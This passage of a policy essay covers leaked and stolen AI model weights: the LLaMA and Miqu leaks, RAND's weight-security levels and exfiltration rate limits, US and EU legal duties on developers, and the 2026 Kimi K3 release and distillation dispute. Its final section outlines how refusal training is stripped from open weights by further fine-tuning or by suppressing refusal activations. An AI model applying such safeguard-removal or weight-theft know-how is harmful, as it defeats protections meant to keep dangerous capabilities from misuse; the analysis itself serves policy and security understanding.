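
The company also sent takedown requests to websites, including GitHub, which removed a tool that helped people download the weights. Such requests are useful against sites with a legal department and a reputation to protect, and making a file harder to find deters most people. But BitTorrent users keep the files on their own computers, so there is no central copy that a company can ask someone to delete. The legal basis for the requests was also uncertain. Takedown requests usually rely on copyright, and it isn't clear that copyright protects weights, since training software rather than a person sets the numbers.

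The copy on Hugging Face described earlier, which somebody other than Meta uploaded, gives some idea of how long the effect lasted.

### What others built within weeks

A week after the leak, the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, free software that could run the smallest LLaMA model on an Apple laptop. The program didn't include the weights, so users had to get them from Meta or from the leak, and by then downloading the leaked copy was quicker.

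Three days later, researchers at Stanford University announced Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. LLaMA was good at continuing text but bad at following instructions, because Meta had trained it only to predict the next word. The Stanford group used one of OpenAI's models to write 52,000 examples of instructions with suitable answers, which cost less than $500. Fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA model on these examples took three hours on eight chips and cost less than $100.

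Meta had used about 82,000 chip-hours to train the original. Stanford used 24, or less than a three-thousandth as many:

$$\frac{82{,}000}{8 \times 3} \approx 3{,}400$$

The group compared Alpaca's answers with the OpenAI model's without knowing which was which, and preferred Alpaca's 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times. The test was weak because the researchers were the judges and the answers were fairly short. Still, it showed that a few hundred dollars could make leaked weights far more useful.

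Meta meant LLaMA for university researchers, and Stanford could get the weights by applying, so Alpaca wasn't strictly a product of the leak. The leak mattered more after Stanford published its examples and training code, because anyone with the leaked weights could then make something similar at home. Within days, people were doing so on a single consumer graphics card.

Stanford put a demonstration of Alpaca online and shut it down about a week later, citing the cost and the model's tendency to produce false or offensive answers. Stanford could do this because the demonstration ran on its own computers, but the shutdown had no effect on the versions other people had made.

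### Two senators write to Meta

On June 6, 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They led the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. They thought Meta should have expected the leak, given how many people had access and how few protections Meta had put in place. They also worried about fraud, spam, malware and harassment.

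In their letter, they gave the example of a note in which someone pretends to be a person's son and asks for money to get out of trouble. They said that ChatGPT refused to write it but LLaMA did. They asked Meta how it had assessed the risks before releasing the model, what it had done to prevent misuse and to limit the harm since the leak, and how it would decide about future releases.

The senators could do little more than ask, because no American law required Meta to keep the weights secret or to test the model before sharing it. Six weeks later Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download and use, including most businesses.

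### Did the LLaMA leak do any harm?

When LLaMA leaked, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted a lot of personalised spam and *phishing*, in which a criminal poses as someone trustworthy to get a password or money. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, were sceptical of the related fear of a flood of disinformation. They argued that writing false stories was already easy and that the hard part was getting people to read and believe them.

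Nobody appears to have publicly traced a serious attack, a large fraud or a death to the leaked weights. Some people certainly used them to generate text that a hosted model would have refused to write, but that alone isn't a measurable harm.

This is only moderately reassuring. Investigators can't tell from a phishing email which model wrote it, so they could easily miss a connection. After July 2023, the effects of the leak also became impossible to separate from those of Meta's own decisions, because a criminal who wanted a free model could download Llama 2. The leak brought unrestricted access forward by about four and a half months.

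The best explanation may be that LLaMA wasn't very dangerous. It was weaker than the models people could already use through ChatGPT, and it couldn't do anything like what EternalBlue did. The leak is good evidence of how quickly weights can spread, but it doesn't help much in predicting what would happen if a much more capable model got out.

### Miqu and the customer's employee

In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu-1-70b" to Hugging Face. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of a model that the French company Mistral AI offered only to customers. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was one of Mistral's and said that an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked it. Mistral had made it by further training Llama 2, the openly released successor to the LLaMA model that leaked in 2023.

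The uploaded files were compressed to between 2 and about 5 bits per parameter. At 5 bits, 70 billion parameters take up about 44 GB, which takes six minutes to download on a gigabit connection. Users soon converted the files to a format that was easier to fine-tune and built new models from them.

Mensch said that the leaked copy carried a watermark. If Mistral marked each customer's copy differently, it could have used the watermark to identify whose copy had leaked, though Mensch didn't say whether it did. That would have helped Mistral decide whom to trust next time, but it wouldn't have removed the copies already circulating. Mistral doesn't seem to have tried very hard to remove them, and Mensch jokingly suggested that the uploader consider crediting the company. He could be relaxed about the leak because the model was old and Mistral had better ones.

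### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

No developer appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. LLaMA and Miqu both leaked after their owners had given copies to other people. At least one smaller company has had models stolen. In October 2022, intruders broke into the repositories of NovelAI, which sells story-writing and image-generating software, and its image models were soon circulating on file-sharing networks.

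Several incidents in 2025 and 2026 sound similar but involved something other than weights:

- *Stolen trade secrets.* In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files for the benefit of Chinese companies. They described the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. They could help a rival to train models, but the rival would still have to do the training.

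- *Leaked source code.* In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally included the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant, in a public software package. Readers could see how the assistant organised its work and what instructions it gave the model. The model stayed on Anthropic's computers. The company asked GitHub to remove copies of the code, with the usual result that some survived.

- *Unauthorised use of a hosted model.* In early 2025 Microsoft took legal action against a group that had used stolen customer credentials to reach OpenAI's image generator on Microsoft's servers and had sold access to others. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a few people had got into Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic was offering only to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities.

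Microsoft could cancel the stolen credentials. The people who had bought access kept any images they had made, but they couldn't make more.

The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. If someone copies a company's weights, the company still has the originals, so it may not notice. If it does notice, it may keep quiet, and a foreign intelligence service that had the weights would have no reason to publish them. The publicly known leaks are mostly those in which somebody wanted to share the file.

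### Why nobody can patch a leaked model

Microsoft's patch fixed Windows on the victims' computers, so North Korea could keep EternalBlue but could no longer use it against a machine with the update. Where patching succeeded, it did so because EternalBlue depended on a single mistake, one company could correct it, and users had good reason to install the correction.

A developer whose model has leaked can update only the copies on its own servers. As with openly published weights, it can't make anyone else switch to a safer version. It also has no dependable equivalent of the kill switch that stopped WannaCry, because anyone who has the weights can run them on a computer with no internet connection.

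Outsiders can still protect the things a model might help somebody attack. If a leaked model is good at finding flaws in software, programmers can use it, or a better one, to find and fix the same flaws first. Banks can phone customers before making an unusual transfer. Companies that make DNA can screen orders. These measures also work against people who have no leaked model, which is a good reason to take them anyway.

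Such protection is much less complete than a patch. EternalBlue was a single exploit that Microsoft understood, whereas a general-purpose model can help with many kinds of harm, including some nobody has thought of yet. Each kind needs its own defence, and some targets are hard to change. A software company can send out an update in a day, but a new vaccine takes months at best, and there is no equivalent update for people who believe a convincing lie.

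Before WannaCry in 2017, defenders had the advantage of a single known flaw, a working patch and two months' notice, yet hundreds of thousands of computers were still unprotected. If a model were stolen, defenders might not know they needed to prepare. Just as the NSA warned Microsoft, a developer could tell the organisations most at risk as soon as it discovers a theft, and explain what the model can do.

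Time helps defenders somewhat. EternalBlue became less useful as people patched their computers, although millions of machines were still vulnerable at the end of 2018. A leaked model also falls behind as developers release better ones and people use them to strengthen their defences. LLaMA, for example, is unimpressive by current standards. But a leaked model keeps its abilities, so one that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so after better models are released.

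### The five questions for leaked exploits and leaked weights

1. *Can a holder copy the thing cheaply?* Yes, and WannaCry could even copy itself. Passing on LLaMA took a person, a large disk and perhaps half an hour.

2. *Does each use consume material?* No, though an exploit can stop working when people repair the flaw that it uses. A leaked model keeps all its abilities, including those its developer has removed from later versions.

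3. *Can its movement be detected?* The public could see both leaks once somebody had posted a link. Before that, the Shadow Brokers had the NSA's tools for at least eight months, and nobody outside can say who else did. A watermark may show where a leaked model came from, but only after someone finds a copy.

4. *Can it be recalled or repaired?* Nobody recalled EternalBlue, LLaMA or Miqu. Microsoft could repair the computers that EternalBlue attacked, and takedown requests removed some of the easiest ways to find LLaMA.

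5. *Is there an identifiable party to sanction?* The owners are easy to find, but the people who leak or misuse the files often aren't. The Shadow Brokers have never been publicly identified. American prosecutors charged six Russian officers over NotPetya and other attacks in October 2020, more than three years after it spread, and Russia is unlikely to hand them over.

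## Legal duties on developers to secure, shut down and recall models

When LLaMA leaked in March 2023, American law didn't require Meta to secure the weights or report the leak. The European Union, California and New York have since passed laws that address both. These laws place duties on the developer, so they can be most effective while the developer still holds every copy. Regulators then have one place to inspect and one company to hold responsible, as with the dairy in the earlier example.

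### RAND's five security levels

In 2024 RAND described the security a frontier developer would need to protect its model weights from theft. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff from AI companies. They sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources and defined a security level (SL) for each group. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

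| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access controls and login checks beyond a password |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights stay on servers, never on staff laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and the company's own employees | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying harder; two independent layers of security |
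| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage; hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stay off outside networks except for production use; eight layers |

The step from SL2 to SL3 is important because SL2 does not cover insider threats, which RAND considers one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. A developer that gives customers copies of its model also depends on their security. For example, an employee of a Mistral customer leaked the company's Miqu model.

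RAND judged in 2024 that SL5, the top security level, was "currently not possible". Some of the equipment didn't exist yet, parts of the work might take years, and companies would probably need help from national security agencies. The requirements are still unsettled, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a proposal for detailed SL5 rules, is still in its first revision.

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some also wanted to cut the number of employees with access to the weights to the low tens, which others thought unnecessary or impractical. A legislature that wrote SL4 into law would therefore impose large costs without knowing exactly how much protection the measures would provide.

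Weights are still easier to guard than the research behind them, because a developer knows which files contain the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a valuable technique may be spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that a short conversation can be enough to reveal some techniques.

### Using a file's size to slow a thief down

Large files take time to move, which gives the developer an advantage. Suppose a model takes up 1.4 TB, like Kimi K3 by the simple calculation, and the system that holds it can send out no more than 1 megabyte (MB) per second. Copying the whole file out would take

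$$\frac{1{,}400{,}000 \text{ MB}}{1 \text{ MB per second}} = 1{,}400{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 16 \text{ days}$$

Copying a large model's weights would take about three hours at a gigabit per second. Limiting the transfer speed so that copying takes two weeks gives the security team time to notice something wrong, provided somebody is watching. RAND combines such limits with logs, automatic alarms and human review. Smaller models take less time to copy under the same limit, so the 130 GB LLaMA file would take only 36 hours.

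A hosted model can work under a limit like this because its answers are much smaller than its weights. If each user receives 50 word fragments a second, at about four bytes each, 1 MB per second is enough for 5,000 conversations at once. But a popular service has far more users than that. RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some called them an extremely useful defence that need not hinder customers, while others called them ineffective and very disruptive.

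### What developers say about their own security

Anthropic adopted stricter protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and said they included early limits on outbound data. It designed them mainly to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, and excluded sophisticated state attacks and some insiders, which seems to place its target a little below RAND's SL3. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's levels to recommend how well to protect models with particular abilities. These recommendations are targets, so outsiders can't tell from them what security the company has achieved.

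Outside estimates of developers' security are rough and don't amount to inspections. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, an expert guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few might have begun SL4, and that some were much further behind. She said no company had stated this publicly.

Developers have a decent reason to keep the details of their defences private, since publishing them in full would also help attackers. But a regulator could inspect those defences in confidence, as bank examiners do with banks. Without a check like this, the public has to rely on developers' own claims about their security.

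### Which developers the laws cover

California's legislature passed the first of these state bills, SB 1047, in 2024. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29 that year, citing concerns about which models it covered. He signed a narrower law, SB 53, exactly a year later.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it substantially. She signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has its own frontier AI measure, SB 315, so developers may face different rules in each state.

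The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train.

| | When it applies | Who has the main duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Never, because of the veto | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing to train |
| SB 53 | From January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
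| RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Much the same developers as SB 53 |
| EU AI Act | From August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Developers of models with systemic risk on the EU market |

The EU gave developers whose models were already on the market until August 2027 to comply. Its threshold is a tenth of the American ones, so it covers more models, including some from companies too small to face SB 53's extra duties.

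### Duties to secure the weights

SB 1047 would have required developers to have security in place before they began training a model. Under the bill's text, listed in AGORA's public database of AI laws as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the protections had to be "reasonable" and take account of sophisticated, well-resourced attackers. That suggests RAND's SL4 or SL5, although a court could have considered what was achievable when deciding what was "reasonable".

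SB 53 lets each large developer set its own security standard. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish and follow a plan that describes how it secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised transfer by insiders and outsiders. A company that promised only SL2 would apparently comply by meeting it, but could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it promised the stricter SL4 and fell short. This gives developers a reason to promise little, though customers and the press can compare their plans.

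Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes a duty in the RAISE Act that matches the one in SB 53. Both laws apply the duty only to unreleased weights, so it ends when a developer publishes them. Under SB 53, a developer doesn't need the state's permission to release a new frontier model's weights, but it must publish a report on the model by the time it does. A large developer must include a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk.

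The EU AI Act requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for a model with systemic risk and for the buildings and equipment that hold it. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives the details, and developers that don't sign it have to show in some other way that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused.

Signatories must set a security goal, roughly equivalent to SL3, that covers at least non-state outside attackers and company insiders. The duty ends when the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. It also doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one already available for download. The abandoned American export rule of 2025 used similar reasoning. Under both, each new release of a strong open-weight model can reduce what other companies must protect.

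The Act exempts many open-weight models from some of its paperwork, but not those with systemic risk. Developers of those models must assess and reduce the risks, just as developers of hosted models must, and they have to do so before release, while they can still withhold the weights.

### Duties to report a theft

If a developer discovers that an intruder has copied its weights and nobody has yet been harmed, a prompt report could give others time to prepare, as the NSA's warning to Microsoft did before the EternalBlue leak.

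Under SB 1047, the developer would have had to tell California's attorney general by March 6. The bill gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, starting when they learned of it or had good reason to believe it had happened. The theft or accidental release of weights counted as a safety incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

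Under SB 53, the developer might not have to report the theft. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, explains that stolen weights count as a "critical safety incident" only if the theft results in death or bodily injury, in which case the developer has 15 days to report it. The law shortens this to 24 hours when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but read literally, it doesn't count a theft as a critical safety incident until someone has been hurt.

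A narrow definition of a reportable incident spares the state from reading about every suspicious login, but it also delays the report until the warning has lost much of its value. Even when someone is hurt, investigators may struggle to prove that the attacker used the stolen model. A better rule would require a developer to report confidentially whenever it has good reason to believe that someone has copied the complete weights of a frontier model. Such reports should be rare enough for the state to handle.

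An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act treated the compromise or release of weights as a safety incident if it provided evidence of increased risk, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. The final version appears to follow California in counting it only if it results in death or injury. It keeps a 72-hour reporting deadline. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to a memo from Governor Hochul quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A slow investigation could therefore delay the report.

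Hochul's memo also addresses modified models. In *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, Berman and Oberfield (2025) interpret the governor's changes as letting a developer distinguish what it controlled from what third parties did. This would especially help developers of open-weight models, who may first learn of a modified version from the news.

The EU's code is stricter about theft. Signatories have five days to make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, and the code doesn't seem to require an injury first. The Act itself requires only that developers report serious incidents "without undue delay".

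If a model is stolen, SB 53 doesn't require the developer to warn hospitals, banks or software companies that somebody might use it to attack them. The authorities would have to pass the warning on, and the law lets California share reports with the federal government and other agencies.

### A shutdown duty limited to the developer's copies

SB 1047 would also have required a developer to be able to shut its model down promptly. A "full shutdown" meant stopping the model's training and every copy and modified version "controlled by a developer". The developer would have had to explain in advance when it would do this and consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. For example, turning off a model without notice could be dangerous if a hospital depends on it.

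The words "controlled by a developer" limited the bill's shutdown requirement, so a developer that had published its weights wouldn't have broken the law merely because it couldn't turn off a copy on someone else's computer.

The bill would still have prohibited a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or a version somebody else made from it, would cause critical harm. Responsibility for a modified version would have moved to the person who modified it only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Stanford's fine-tuning of LLaMA cost less than $100. A developer covered by the bill would have had to consider cheap changes like that, including the removal of safeguards, when it tested its model.

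The duty should probably fall on the developer, since it is the last party that can prevent the release. The duty is also a heavy burden, because the developer would have to predict what thousands of strangers might do. A cautious developer might not publish a model that would mostly have helped people.

SB 1047 would also have required operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were and be able to shut down their computing resources, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. In principle, this could have stopped somebody from running a stolen model in a rented data centre. But the bill defined a cluster as having a capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100 chips at the speed used in the earlier examples. Kimi K3's weights fit on 18 to 20 of those chips. The duty also would have applied only to customers using enough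 computing power to train a covered model, so it would have missed most people who only wanted to run one.

SB 53 has no shutdown duty. A draft would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control during a critical incident, according to a later California State Assembly analysis. The enacted law omits that requirement.

### What an EU recall order could achieve

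Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict access to a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, a power that the California law doesn't provide. The Commission can first discuss the problem with the developer, which may offer binding commitments instead. It can fine a developer that disobeys up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, a much stronger deterrent than SB 53's $1 million.

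The wording comes from the law on physical products. The Act defines recalling an AI system as trying to get it back, take it out of service or disable its use. Whoever returns a file can keep a copy, so what a recall order can achieve depends on who controls the computers running the system.

If the model is hosted, the developer can stop serving it to European customers within hours, and they all lose access at once. The developer can also restrict the model to vetted users or remove a dangerous feature. This works better than a drug recall, because nobody has leftover stock at home. But people elsewhere might keep their access, since the Commission regulates the European market. The order also wouldn't undo anything users had already learned or built with the model's help.

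If a developer is ordered to recall a model whose weights it has published, it can remove them from its own website and ask platforms such as Hugging Face to delete their copies. It can also stop supporting the model and withdraw any hosted version. Large European companies would probably stop using it too. But the order wouldn't remove the copies on other people's computers, just as Meta's takedown requests for LLaMA didn't.

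Ordering a developer to shut down a stolen model wouldn't affect the thief's copy. It could also harm law-abiding users, who would lose a hosted model they might be using for defence. A more useful order would require the developer to fix its security and help the authorities work out what the stolen model can do.

The Commission's enforcement powers date only from August 2026, so there has been little time to see how it would use them. The threat of an order to withdraw a hosted model may matter more than the order itself, because it gives the developer a reason to cooperate early. The threat is weaker once the weights are published, because complying with an order would then hurt the developer less and achieve less.

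### Regulating the company instead of the model

Coverage under the laws above mostly depends on how much computing went into a model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that it should depend on the company instead, for example on whether it spends more than $1 billion a year developing advanced general-purpose AI. Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House science office.

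Training compute may be becoming a poor guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, was good at mathematics and programming but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Models like this do better when they have more time to work on a question, and a threshold based only on the operations used in training doesn't reflect that. Lawyers would also have to decide whether, when one model writes the training text for another, the computing used to produce that text counts toward the new model's total. Different states might give different answers, and companies would have an incentive to choose whichever kept them below the limit.

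A law could instead apply to any model with dangerous abilities, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that this would reward developers for not testing for those abilities. A spending threshold is simpler and doesn't depend on test results.

The argument for regulating companies rather than individual models is especially strong on security. A thief exploits a careless employee or a badly protected server, which are problems with the company, whichever model it is training. A rule about models would also fail to cover a developer that left a valuable research secret unprotected or quietly abolished its safety committee.

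They compare AI companies to banks. A drug doesn't usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe account risky overnight. Regulators therefore approve drugs one at a time but supervise banks continuously. The comparison fits hosted models well, since the developer can change them every week. Published weights are more like drugs in this respect, except that users can modify their copies.

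Companies might try to avoid the threshold by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to handle such tricks, and that with so few companies at the frontier, an attempt would be obvious. SB 53's revenue test has a similar safeguard, since it combines the revenue of affiliated companies.

The complaint that this approach misses whoever holds a copy is harder to answer. Someone who downloads a leaked model and spends a few hundred dollars on fine-tuning is nowhere near $1 billion. Eventually, the approach will miss smaller developers too. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, an ability that takes $1 billion of computing today would take about $16 million in four years, even if chips got no cheaper.

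Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their proposal may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread widely, but argue that the leading companies would still need special attention because the newest models would bring new risks that somebody would have to investigate. They write that they "do not have any very good answer" for everyone behind the frontier. Strict limits on possessing models could threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They would rather spend heavily on protecting critical infrastructure, partly by using the most advanced models for defence.

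This is a good reply for theft, because weights have to be stolen from someone who holds them, and a rule that makes ten large companies more secure can prevent copies from reaching thousands of strangers. The rule does much less about a company that publishes its weights lawfully, or one in a country that doesn't enforce it. California's legislators recognised part of the problem when they passed SB 53. They found that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that the state may then need another law.

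### The five questions for duties on developers

1. *Can a holder copy the thing cheaply?* Yes, but good security can keep outsiders from becoming holders. An output limit can turn a three-hour transfer into one that takes 16 days.

2. *Does each use consume material?* No. With a hosted model, however, every answer requires the developer's computers, so a shutdown ends the use much as an empty pharmacy would.

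3. *Can its movement be detected?* The developer has a fair chance if it keeps the weights in a few places and watches what leaves them. The state may hear about a theft much later, or never under SB 53 if nobody gets hurt.

4. *Can it be recalled or repaired?* A developer can withdraw or correct a hosted model within hours. The EU can order the recall of a published one, but only people willing to obey will delete their copies.

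5. *Is there an identifiable party to sanction?* Yes, as long as the regulator is concerned with the developer. The laws have much less to offer against a person who steals the weights or downloads them and removes the safeguards.

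## The release of Kimi K3 and copying by distillation

The duties that California, New York and the EU place on developers work best while a developer holds every copy of its model. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, which let others have their own copies. The model was almost as capable as the best American models, and the US government spent several weeks considering how to respond.

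American officials also accused Moonshot of copying part of an American model without having its weights, by collecting the model's answers in bulk and training its own model on them. This method is called distillation.

### How close Kimi K3 came to the best closed models

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted model in mid-July and published its weights on July 27. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, calls it the largest open-weight model so far. According to Moonshot AI's documentation, *Kimi K3*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them, about 4 percent, for any one word fragment. This greatly reduces the computation needed for each answer, but whoever runs the model still needs enough memory for all the weights.

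Moonshot published scores on dozens of tests. Four of them give the general picture:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 |
| HLE-Full, without tools (very hard questions in many subjects) | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |
| ProgramBench (rebuilding software from scratch) | 77.8 | 76.8 | 77.6 |
| FrontierSWE (difficult programming) | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 |

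Moonshot chose these tests and ran many of them itself. Some of its competitors' scores may also have been lower because of safeguards rather than a lack of ability. In Moonshot's own programming test, which includes cybersecurity tasks, 10 of the 80 tasks set off a filter on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Kimi K3 also came close to the leading models in an outside ranking. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that it came fourth in the world on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, a little behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had estimated in late 2025 that open models were roughly four to eight months behind the best closed ones in general ability. The gap in hacking ability could be larger or smaller.

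Kimi K3 also shows that a compute threshold can miss a highly capable model. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that the most compute used to train any released Chinese model was about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If so, Kimi K3, which ranked fourth in the world, used at most about a fifth of the 10²⁶-operation threshold in the California and New York laws.

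### The threat of a ban

Within days of the launch, Axios reported that the Trump administration was looking at measures that could amount to a ban on Chinese models. According to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, officials had considered sanctions, security warnings, and an executive order that would make American companies liable for the Chinese models they hosted. The Commerce Department had drafted rules against Chinese open models a year earlier, but advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked them.

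The New York Times later described similar discussions among the White House chief of staff and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* relays that the options included a trade blacklist and a ban on business between American cloud companies and the Chinese developers. Officials also discussed which models federal agencies should be allowed to use.

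All of these measures work through companies that have something to lose, and none of them would delete a copy. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate AI companies rather than models and now works on strategy at OpenAI, predicted that the government wouldn't need a formal ban. "You just create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off," he wrote. He also warned that if the large cloud companies stopped hosting Chinese models, start-ups would go to less trustworthy providers.

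On July 22 Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, wrote on X that Moonshot had broken the rules to build Kimi K3 by using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand and distilling Anthropic's Fable model. He said the company had distilled Fable through a platform that kept changing its means of access to avoid detection, and he distinguished this from legitimate distillation. Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions would be "on the table" when covert distillation amounted to intellectual property theft.

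### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

On July 24 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter urging the government not to restrict open-weight models. Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 companies among the first signatories. The later version on Microsoft's website, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 200, including Google, Meta and OpenAI.

The letter's signatories argue that open weights let a university or small business build on an advanced model without training one or paying the highest prices for every task. Open weights also let customers keep their data on their own computers and avoid depending on one supplier. The signatories argue that closed models can fail too, and that outsiders may not be able to tell. They acknowledge "real and distinct risks", including that a developer loses control of the weights after release, but want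 protections aimed at demonstrated harms.

Anthropic didn't sign. On July 27, the day the Kimi K3 weights came out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on its website that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He considers models without dangerous abilities a public good. He also thinks banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

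Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for military superiority or repression. That danger doesn't depend on whether anyone publishes the weights, and he thinks the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret. He wants tighter chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would have to be worldwide, and he thinks China might cooperate to prevent biological weapons because that is in its interest too.

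Both sides reject a ban and accept targeted rules against unlawful distillation. They disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei also wants a compulsory test before release, which the letter doesn't endorse.

### What happened between August and December

After the protests from Silicon Valley, the administration put off the harsher measures and focused on making American models more competitive, according to the Times report. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the administration had put no Chinese developer on the trade blacklist over distillation. In November the Commerce Department blacklisted a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*. Alibaba responded that the subsidiary had never diverted restricted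 chips.

Congress has focused on what the government buys. The China FIREWALL Act, a bill from October 1, would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software that relies on them. A section of the Senate's draft defence bill would apply similar limits to the Defense Department and names ten companies, including Moonshot. The section also covers models "substantially derived" from those companies' models by fine-tuning or distillation.

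That last provision would be hard to enforce against a dishonest contractor. Weights don't record where the training text came from, so an official would have to rely on the contractor's documents or on similarities between the two models' answers. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that negotiators were close to releasing the final defence bill in early December, and that it would probably include new chip controls. The section on Chinese models was not yet law.

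China may restrict the export of its own models before the United States restricts their use. On October 16 its commerce and science ministries proposed export licences for the weights and unpublished technology of the most advanced models. ChinaTalk reads the draft as covering any model that meets one of three tests: at least 10²⁶ training operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten best on some measure. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes the parameter and ranking tests as applying to models trained on "important data", which would make the rule narrower.

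Kimi K3 has more than 2 trillion parameters, but a commerce ministry spokesperson said China's proposed export controls wouldn't cover technology already in the public domain, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The ministry also promised automatic licences for open-source development. ChinaTalk points out that developers have a reason to publish their next models before the rule becomes final. American export law created a similar incentive by excluding published software.

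Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the consultation was due to end on November 15. No final rule seems to have appeared by early December. In the meantime, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance. A Chinese official could therefore stop a future release, or at least learn of it beforehand, which no American official could do with Kimi K3.

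### Why safeguards come off

After the main training, a developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, usually with far fewer examples. This changes how the model responds but leaves in place most of what it learned, including any hazardous information.

Someone with the weights can remove the model's refusals by training it further on examples in which it doesn't refuse. They can also find the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and suppress it, which is how people make the "abliterated" models on Hugging Face. Neither method has to teach the model the hazardous information, so both take a tiny fraction of the computing used to train it originally.

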